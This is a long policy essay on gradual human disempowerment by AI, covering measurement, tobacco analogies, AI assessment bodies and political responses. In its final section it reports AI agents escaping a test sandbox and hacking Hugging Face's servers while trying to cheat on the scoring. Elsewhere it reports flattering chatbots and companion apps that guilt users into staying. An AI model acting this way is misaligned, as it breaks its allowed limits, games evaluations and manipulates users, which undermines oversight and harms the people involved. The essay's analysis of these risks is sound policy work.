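Anthropic keeps three of the five series, and nobody outside the company can repeat its measurements. It deserves some credit for publishing results unfavorable to its product, but it could stop publishing at any time. Its own models also produced the ratings for both the conversation study and the research figure. When the company replaces the rating model, the new one may rate the same conversations differently. Keeling's team could check their instrument against bottled gas of known concentration. Similarly, researchers could test each new rating model on a fixed set of conversations that people had already rated.

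*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that AI developers use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight. It calls for ways to measure the extent, speed and effect of automation in AI research. Outsiders could design such a measure but would need the companies' records to apply it.

Legislators could require those records, as Congress required factories to report their toxic releases. Factories could report in pounds, but AI companies would first have to agree on what counts as AI leading a project. Even then, they could meet an official standard without reducing the danger, as cigarette companies did with tar figures. Users could also donate their conversations to independent researchers, who could compare them with the companies' records. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the comparison would still catch large errors.

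Statistical offices could collect some of the missing data without the AI companies' help. The Census Bureau has already run a survey supplement that asks firms which business functions and worker tasks involve AI, and it could also ask whether anyone can overrule the system.

### Whether delegation is a harm

Even perfect figures on AI use would not show disempowerment if people lose nothing by delegating. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this objection. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered in their sense, and neither is a patient who defers to a good doctor. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly argue that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep real decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They count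 a loss as permanent disempowerment only if there is no realistic way back.

The objection is good and counts against most of the series in the table. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI system to decide which patients to treat first. At one, nurses still make these decisions themselves on some days and overrule the system when they disagree with it, while at the other, the nurses who knew how to make them have left. A survey of AI use would record the hospitals as identical.

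A better indicator would show whether people could still manage without the AI system or change it. A hospital could switch the system off for a day and record how well staff cope, much as it tests its backup generators. Counting how often staff overrule the system is not enough, because a low count may mean that the system is usually right or that nobody is checking. Nothing obliges hospitals to publish the results of such shutdown tests, and the United Nations panel found that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement.

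A test like this can show that people are losing the ability to take a job back from AI, but by the time it shows that the loss is permanent, it may be too late to act. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, which they write as a subtraction. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the gap can't yet be calculated.

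### Trends that provoke a response

Jedlička doubts that anyone could forecast disempowerment by extending a trend. He argues that gradual scenarios are technologically deterministic because they depict technology developing under its own momentum while people's attitudes stay much as they are now. In his view, trends can reverse, and a single event can permanently change a society's course.

This is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and regulation but expect them to weaken and fail as companies stop needing workers and governments gain AI tools to predict and prevent unrest. If Jedlička is right that the outcome is open, an index should also count what helps people keep or regain control, such as union contracts that limit AI, laws that reserve decisions for people, and companies that give work back to their staff. An index that counted only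 the spread of AI would probably rise even in years when people were regaining control.

He also notes that economists' indices and models can help create what they are meant to measure. A rumour that a bank is failing can start the run that makes it fail. A published adoption rate might have a similar effect if managers concluded from it that they were falling behind their rivals. A well-known index of disempowerment could have the opposite effect by alarming people into restricting AI. The index would then fall, and the original forecast would look mistaken. Similarly, the EPA projected millions of American deaths from skin cancer without controls on CFCs, and those deaths will not occur because governments adopted the controls.

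## Can a harm people choose and enjoy hold attention?

Even people alarmed by an index of disempowerment may object to limits on something they chose to use and mostly like. Tobacco campaigners faced this objection for decades. A government could cut sulphur emissions without telling anyone how to live, but rules on cigarettes concerned what adults did to their own lungs. Many legislators held some version of John Stuart Mill's 1859 argument that a society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. American packets also carried a health warning from 1966, so cigarette companies could say that smokers knew the risk and had accepted it.

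Findings about bystanders, addiction and teenage smokers gradually weakened the argument that smoking was a personal choice. AI can be tested on the same points, since most people who rely on a chatbot also do so by choice.

### Harm to other people

In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a 14-year study of about 91,500 non-smoking wives. Those whose husbands smoked 20 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at nearly twice the rate of those whose husbands did not smoke, and the risk rose with the number of cigarettes. *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, a history of Hirayama's project, describes how tobacco companies mobilised friendly scientists to discredit him. A Brown & Williamson memo from that July recorded that two of the industry's advisers thought he was right.

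The evidence that smoking harmed non-smokers was weaker than the evidence that it harmed smokers. *Passive smoking*, a review from the period, found the published studies consistent with a 20–50% increase in risk, but with wide margins of error. Some of the wives classed as non-smokers may also have been former smokers. Later, *Second-Hand Smoke Exposure and Risk of Lung Cancer Among Nonsmokers*, a pooled analysis of American studies, also found a significant risk from a spouse's smoking.

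The risk to any one bystander was small. At the lung cancer death rates Doll and Hill found among British doctors, a 30% increase would mean about two extra deaths a year per 100,000 non-smokers, while heavy smoking adds about 160 per 100,000 heavy smokers. The bystanders' deaths mattered more politically because bystanders had not agreed to the risk.

The Surgeon General's 1986 report concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers, and that separating smokers within the same room reduces exposure but does not end it. This undermined the usual compromise, the smoking section. Campaigners had already won some restrictions when their main complaint was that smoke was unpleasant, but the evidence of harm gave them a reason that employers and airlines could not dismiss as a matter of taste.

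### Addiction, teenagers and regret

In 1964, the Surgeon General's committee called smoking a habit rather than an addiction. The Surgeon General's 1988 report reversed this, concluding that nicotine is addictive through processes similar to those that make heroin and cocaine addictive. Someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to quit is no longer choosing to smoke in the ordinary sense. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies still told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

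If the real choice is whether to smoke the first few cigarettes, the age at which people make it matters. The Surgeon General reported in 1994 that nearly everyone who takes up tobacco first tries it before finishing high school. The industry knew it relied on young customers, and a 1984 R. J. Reynolds document called younger adults the only source of "replacement smokers". In 1991, researchers found that 91% of six-year-olds could match the company's cartoon camel with a cigarette. Hardly anyone defends a child's right to smoke, so limits on advertising and sales to minors had much broader support than limits on adults.

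Smokers' own views gave little support to the case for the freedom to smoke. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004), by Geoffrey Fong and colleagues, draws on telephone interviews with more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. In each country, about 90% agreed that they would not have started smoking if they had to do it over again. Regret was more common among people who had tried to quit more often and who felt more addicted. Fong and colleagues thought this cast doubt on some economists' argument that people can take up an addictive product rationally, weighing the pleasure against the later harm.

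Later figures are lower, perhaps because the smokers who regretted it most have since quit. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) found that in 2014, 71.5% of American smokers regretted starting. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) gives 74% for that country in 2023. Even so, most of the smokers whose freedom a politician defends wish they had never started.

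### Why alcohol has had an easier time

The World Health Organization estimates that alcohol killed about 2.6 million people in 2019, more than a third of tobacco's yearly toll. Its members adopted a global strategy on alcohol in 2010, but the strategy is not binding, and there is no alcohol treaty like the one on tobacco.

Alcohol also harms people other than the drinker. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her thirteen-year-old daughter. Four years later, Congress pushed the states to raise the drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold highway money. US deaths in drunk-driving crashes fell from about 21,000 in 1982 to under 10,000 in 2011. But the campaign opposed driving after drinking, so it did not threaten people who drank at home and stayed there. Cigarette smoke, by contrast, reached bystanders whenever someone smoked near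 them, so campaigners could object to ordinary smoking.

Most drinkers never become dependent, and for decades many doctors thought a daily glass of wine protected the heart. Brewers and distillers can therefore tell customers to drink responsibly, which blames a minority of heavy drinkers, while no cigarette company could make a similar slogan convincing. Drinkers are also a majority of adults in many rich countries, whereas fewer than a third of American adults smoked by the time of the 1986 report.

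### Companions and loneliness

So far, reliance on AI looks more like drinking than smoking, because many people benefit from it and some are harmed. AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, are an example. According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), experiments suggest that talking to one can relieve loneliness for a while, especially if users feel heard. Research on longer use suggests that it can also deepen the isolation that led people to the companion.

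*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users mostly stayed heavy users. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others in person had lower well-being. Multiplying the two associations gives an effect on well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, too small to notice in a single person. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so users who had fewer friends to see may have talked to chatbots more. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample had also dropped out.

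The evidence on addiction is thinner. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people who seek out a companion may get more attached than people who are assigned one. The same review cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional pressure, such as guilt, when users said goodbye. This kept people talking longer.

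*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified "satisfied dependents", a group who report less loneliness but more problematic use than other users. They would be hard to recruit to a campaign. Fong's typical smoker was dependent and regretted it, and a survey that asked chatbot users his question would show whether satisfaction or regret is more common among them.

### Flattery and lost practice

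Flattering chatbots may provide the closest parallel to second-hand smoke, which harms people other than the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that every writer was at fault, but the models on average told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

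The researchers then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, people read an imaginary dispute and an AI system's reply to it. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imaginary dispute, at 62% and 28%. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted that chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

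The friend or spouse who never gets an apology is a bystander who did not choose to use the chatbot. But the researchers measured what people intended just after reading or chatting, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Users also do not always welcome flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 after people complained that it praised everything they wrote.

Results on thinking skills are also mixed. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. Students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 17% lower than the others once they had to work without it. A version that helped students solve problems without simply giving the answers did little or no damage. In a smaller study in Ghana, undergraduates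 who used ChatGPT improved at critical thinking. If the harm depends on how people use a chatbot, its maker can advise responsible use, as brewers do. Still, about a quarter of American teenagers in a Pew survey were concerned about AI's effect on society, most commonly because people might rely on it too much and lose their creativity and critical thinking (Fortune, 2026).

### Children and the courts

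The politics of AI most resembles that of tobacco where children are involved. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text, and many of their claims resemble those Meta had settled in August. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accused the company of engineering ChatGPT "to maximize compulsive use among minors" (RadarOnline, *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States*, 2026). Lawyers also filed three private suits that week (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, and the other two concern users who say it caused their psychosis. OpenAI can contest all of these allegations.

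Such cases can badly hurt a small company like Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued it in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company and Google settled her case in January 2026, the same month Kentucky also sued (The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*). In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with more than 20 million monthly users, citing legal and regulatory difficulties among other problems (L.A. Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026)). Cigarette companies, by contrast, had held out against smokers' lawsuits for forty years.

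Legislators have responded too. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is software. *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1*, from the conservative think tank IFS, reports that New York City has barred AI from classrooms up to eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year and blocked companion chatbots for all grades. In IFS's own poll, 75% of parents supported a pause on AI in schools.

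These measures may reduce the worst harm from AI while leaving ordinary use alone, as the drink-driving laws did for alcohol. A company could provide the better safeguards that plaintiffs seek in a lawsuit over a teenager's death while adults kept handing over more of their work and decisions to AI.

### A trap that nobody can leave alone

Smokers' regret showed that people can keep buying something they wish they had never tried. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) found that this can also happen without addiction. They offered more than 1,000 American college students money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Active users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate TikTok and $47 to deactivate Instagram, so both apps looked valuable. For TikTok, the price fell to $39 if the other participating students at their university were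 also deactivating it.

The researchers then asked users how much they would value having every participating student, themselves included, deactivate their accounts. Users were now willing to pay an average of $24 for this on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something.

The reasoning behind the experiment fits into two lines. Let *u*(1) be what an average student gets from using TikTok while others use it, and *u*(0) what they get from staying off it while others use it. A world without TikTok counts as zero. Then

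*u*(1) − *u*(0) = 55 and *u*(1) = −24, so *u*(0) = −79.

The average user was $24 worse off than if TikTok had not existed, but would have been $79 worse off if they alone had left. It therefore made sense for each user to stay, and the most common reason they gave was the fear of missing out.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, users wanted the apps to exist, which suggests that the students were not just expressing dislike of phones or technology companies. A more serious limit is that only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been more tired of the app than other students. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue that the result strengthens the case for taxes, restrictions on children's use, and rules against features that make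 life worse for non-users.

Parents appear to be in a similar trap over AI. In the main experiment in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, 993 American parents of teenagers were willing to pay over 60% more for a premium chatbot subscription for their child if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if 20% did. Bursztyn and colleagues told about half of the parents the Turkish test results. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning but were willing to pay just as much. But 57% of them said they would prefer a world in which no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

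Counting subscriptions would classify these parents as satisfied customers, though many of them want a ban. They might support a rule that applied to everyone even if warnings never changed what they bought. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar pressure on companies and governments, which adopt AI partly because their rivals do. Companion chatbots probably fit the model less well, since nobody falls behind others by not having one.

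### Benefits, deaths and bystanders

The comparison with tobacco is weakest on benefits. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a random sum between $1 and $500. It estimates that the average user would want $124.50 and that the total benefit to Americans is about $172 billion a year. The median was only about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts account for most of the value. The offers were hypothetical, and each person was asked about leaving while everyone else stayed. The $55 for TikTok was also for leaving while others stayed, so the chatbot estimate cannot rule out a trap. Still, 12% of users refused even $500, and few of them would welcome a campaign on their behalf.

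AI reliance also has no death count like the one health agencies estimated for smoking. The lawsuits against AI companies concern individual deaths. To estimate a total, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use them, and the comparison could be skewed if people who were already lonely or ill are more likely to confide in a chatbot. Fisher raised the same kind of objection about cigarettes, and it took very large differences in risk to answer him. Even a good count of deaths would miss a gradual loss of influence, which might not kill anyone.

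The third parties are also harder to identify. If a firm hands its hiring or lending decisions to AI, the people harmed may be job applicants, borrowers, or workers at a rival firm that feels obliged to do the same. Much like the wives in Hirayama's study, they are exposed to a risk that somebody else chose. But those women knew whose smoke they were breathing, while a rejected applicant may never learn that an AI system made the decision.

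## Can AI assessment bodies do what the IPCC did?

Rejected applicants can't complain about an AI system's decision if they never learn that it made one, so somebody else has to notice the pattern across thousands of cases. Two international bodies now review the evidence on AI roughly as the IPCC reviews climate science. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

### The International AI Safety Report

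In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending governments agreed to support a shared review of the science. Britain asked Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. The team added two shorter updates that autumn because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, in time for the summit in New Delhi.

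More than 30 people write the report, and Bengio has the final say. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also comment on a draft, as do civil society groups. The writers use comments where they think it appropriate, whereas IPCC authors have to answer each one in writing.

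The project depends heavily on the British government. Nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the other five work for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. If the British government lost interest, it could probably end the series on its own. China is listed among the countries that nominated advisers, but the United States is not, although many of the writers work at American universities.

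### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Members adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They disclose conflicts of interest and elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus*. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

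The agreement did not last. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations. Newsday quotes an American diplomat calling the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Two of the 40 members are still American.

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The United Nations report shows signs of haste. Its main text says that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, but the executive summary changes the year to 1945 and omits that the figure is only for the United States. This error is much smaller than the IPCC's about Himalayan glaciers, but more rounds of review might have caught it.

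The founding resolution also bars the panel from considering military uses of AI, which matter for gradual disempowerment. Governments have always needed citizens to serve as soldiers, and a government that could fight with machines would depend less on their willingness. The panel can still study AI in courts and welfare offices.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, which assesses a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel did not predict a severe case of loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident did not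 show that people could control more capable agents.

### Comparison with the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1988, two UN agencies | 2023, Bletchley Park summit | 2025, UN General Assembly |
| Mandate | Climate science, impacts and ways to cut emissions | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
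| Who decides the text | Scientists write; governments approve the summaries line by line | The chair and writers | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Role of governments | Agree the scope, schedule and budget | Nominate advisers | Appoint members; no approval of findings |
| Schedule | Full assessment every five to eight years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
| Funding | Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments | Staff from the British government and Mila | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
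| Main meetings it informs | Yearly climate conferences | AI summits | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

The largest difference is in the role of governments. A plenary of all its member governments sets the IPCC's rules, and the UN's AI panel has no such plenary. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, describes the dispute over the role of governments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely won. Governments also could not agree on detailed working rules, so they left the resolution vague.

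This makes the panel faster and harder to obstruct. Its members need no government's permission to publish, so a dispute like the one over the IPCC's seventh assessment could not delay the panel's report. But no government has to accept the panel's findings, whereas the IPCC's member governments, including Saudi Arabia, have approved every line of its summaries.

*Global Environmental Assessments* judges an assessment by whether its intended users find it relevant, credible and legitimate. The UN panel probably does best on legitimacy, since the Assembly appointed its members from every region. The International AI Safety Report is reviewed more thoroughly, which helps its credibility, but a rich country runs it. The UN panel's links to industry may hurt its credibility. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. He also notes that the panel's briefs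 get less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports, and the panel released its brief on Hugging Face as an "advance unedited version".

Both AI assessment bodies are weakest on relevance to a decision. Delegates read the ozone assessments because they had to vote on new limits, but the meetings that receive the AI reports have no limits to vote on. The United States, the country with the most to decide, has also kept its distance from both bodies. It has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, according to estimates cited by the UN panel. In the ozone talks, the United States pressed for controls even though DuPont, which made CFCs, was an American company.

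### How much space slow harms get

The 2026 safety report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its contents page gives a rough idea of the priorities:

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | 5 |
| Influence and manipulation | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 |
| Biological and chemical risks | 7 |
| Reliability | 5 |
| Loss of control | 8 |
| Labour markets | 5 |
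| Human autonomy | 7 |

Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which could each cause a sudden disaster, take up 22 pages, against 12 for labour markets and autonomy. Manipulation could belong to either group. Autonomy gets a respectable seven pages, about as many as weapons and cyberattacks each get, and the 2025 edition had no section on it. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, were among the writers, so that paper's idea has advocates inside the process.

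The International AI Safety Report now gives less space to concentration of power. The 2025 edition had a section on market concentration, but the 2026 edition has none. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

The UN panel has given concentration more prominence. One of the eight main findings in its July report is that only a handful of actors have trained the most advanced models. The panel warns that this could "enable authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. It adds that governments that rely on wage taxes could lose revenue if production shifts from labour to capital. It also cites a scenario of full automation in which output grows about tenfold while labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise similar points,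 but the panel doesn't connect them into a single process.

The UN report gives autonomy less attention than its headings suggest. Autonomy appears in the title of a chapter on culture, flourishing and child safety, but the chapter's main points are about neglected languages, abuse images, AI companions and chatbots used for therapy. The report lists cumulative effects last among seven gaps in the evidence. The panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work, and has mentioned none on the loss of human influence.

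### The meetings they inform

The AI summits have no treaty or permanent secretariat, and each host chooses the theme. Safety was in the title only at Bletchley Park. Paris held an "Action" summit and New Delhi an "Impact" summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's closing statement. The gaps between summits have grown from six months to nine, then twelve, and the next one, in Switzerland in June 2027, will come sixteen months after New Delhi. The safety report has come out on a more regular schedule than the summits it was created to inform.

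The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is more firmly scheduled, because the resolution that created the panel also created the Dialogue and requires the panel to present its findings there. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel had released its report less than a week before, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), so few delegations can have studied it closely. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, listed safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to IISD, a research organisation that follows UN meetings. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and the panel will produce its next yearly report for that meeting, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

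The UN and Barbados held an extra meeting, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, on 23 November 2026. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg that the background to the summit was rising concern over AI models that had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He also said that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches that September, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

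At the summit, Guterres asked for comparable safety assessments, shared terms and lessons from serious incidents, backed by independent oversight, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency. Participants did not negotiate rules, but at the close he called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework. That is an early step, well short of even the 1979 air pollution convention, which set up regular meetings. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

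### Following the latest incident

Much of what these bodies did in 2026 supports the view that they follow events. The UN panel was free to choose any subject for its first brief and chose the year's most famous AI accident. It had good reason, since governments wanted an explanation and ignoring the breach would have made the panel look irrelevant. But it was an odd choice, because the safety report had narrowed its scope to frontier risks and left the broader ones to the UN panel, which then devoted its first brief to a frontier risk.

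The brief's account of loss of control also leaves out the gradual kind. Bengio's three conditions for loss of control are a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In gradual disempowerment, every AI system could be doing what its owner asked, and people might still find that they could not stop using the systems because nobody remembered how to do the work.

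Yearly reports also favour news, and a loss of influence that proceeds at the same rate each year will rarely count as news. The 2026 safety report has a page near the front listing seven key developments since the previous edition, including gold-medal results in mathematics, new safeguards against biological weapons and evidence of AI in real cyberattacks. The closest to a slow harm is the rapid spread of AI use, to at least 700 million people a week. When asked at a session on the report in New Delhi what had changed since 2025, Bengio named AI agents that run for long periods with less human oversight (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026)).

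The same thing happens in the politics around the reports. When the UN Security Council met on AI in September 2026, it heard from technology executives and Bengio, but not from Ressa. The two co-chairs emphasise different dangers. At the launch of the July report, Bengio spoke of deceptive AI and catastrophic harm, while Ressa said the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion piece by a former OECD official, criticises the Council's briefing for leaving out AI's social, economic and labour effects. The omission is not surprising, since the Council's mandate is peace and security. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to respond when AI systems cross dangerous capability thresholds, but gradual harm may occur without any system crossing one.

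### How they could carry a structural risk

The strongest reason to expect more from these bodies is that they will keep reporting when there has been no incident. The UN panel's members serve until February 2029 and owe the Assembly a report every year. If 2027 passes without an incident, they will still need a subject, and slower effects are the obvious choice. One of the two roundtables planned for Bridgetown was on access and cultural representation, and Gill told Goldberg that he wanted to widen a debate that often centres on a few laboratories in the United States and China.

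Political leaders have also begun to talk about AI concentrating power. In Bridgetown, Guterres said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a few companies and people (dpa-AFX). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said only governments willing to regulate could curb this. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* also reports her warning that inequality will grow if a few wealthy regions keep control of AI. These remarks resemble the UN panel's finding on concentration and give the subject an audience it lacked a few years ago.

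Their concern only partly overlaps with gradual disempowerment. Guterres described power moving from governments to companies, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that it will move away from people altogether. A government could break up the largest AI companies and still have an economy in which thousands of smaller firms had replaced their workers with AI. Concentration is easier to explain because it has identifiable winners and published figures, so campaigners may find it the best way to introduce the wider subject. It may also lead them to remedies that solve only part of the problem.

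The IPCC's history suggests that a cautious first statement can be useful, because later assessments made news by reporting more confidence. The safety report has called society-wide effects on autonomy "highly speculative". If each edition examines the same claim, a change in that wording would be news even in a year without an accident. This would require keeping the section, which could easily be dropped, as the one on market concentration was.

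Governments can also request reports on specific topics. The IPCC wrote its special report on 1.5 °C because governments requested one at the 2015 Paris conference. The UN panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks that member states set. A group of countries could use the New York Dialogue in May 2027 to request a brief on how people's influence over their economies and governments is changing. The panel would have little evidence to review, but it could specify which figures statistical offices should start collecting. In its July report, the panel already recommends that countries update their statistics on AI and that developers give more access to the people who compile those statistics.

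## Can AI incidents and campaigns carry a gradual problem?

Statistical offices could start collecting better figures on AI without any news coverage. The breach of Hugging Face, which the UN panel chose for its first brief, was still in the news four months later. It has come closer than any other AI incident to being a focusing event, so it is the best available test of whether a sudden shock can also draw attention to a slow harm.

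### What the breach changed

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, though nobody had told them to. According to Infobae's summary of AI100, a review of AI that Stanford University organises every five years, the agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that it seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

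Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. They could hardly have written the whole bill in two days, so the breach probably opened one of Kingdon's policy windows for a proposal they already had. But the act might not cover the breach itself, a gap that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points to. The bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that companies offer to others, while the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

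Some of the other responses had less to do with the breach than they seem to. The Republican senator Josh Hawley did open an inquiry into OpenAI over it in September. An official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident was the cause (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)).

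Nautilus's *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* dates the surge of alarm to September, about two months after the breach, when company insiders began to warn the public. The Indian Express's *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over what he saw as a reckless race, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. At the end of the month, six technology executives signed an accord with President Trump, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary and mostly about having auditors assess safety. The breach evidently needed people to interpret it, as Knaggård would expect.

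Americans were uneasy about AI before July, but few ranked it as a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, ending on 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. In July the figure was 4% in a poll for Puck (2026), slightly below the environment and climate change. After the breach, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. That was up from 36% in August, but a three-point rise is within the sampling error of a poll of 1,277 people.

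The November midterm elections look like a much bigger change. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. But Puck made people choose between issues, while the exit poll asked about a single issue that combined AI with data centres. Someone who objects to a nearby data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills may not be thinking about AI agents.

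### Opening the agenda or crowding it

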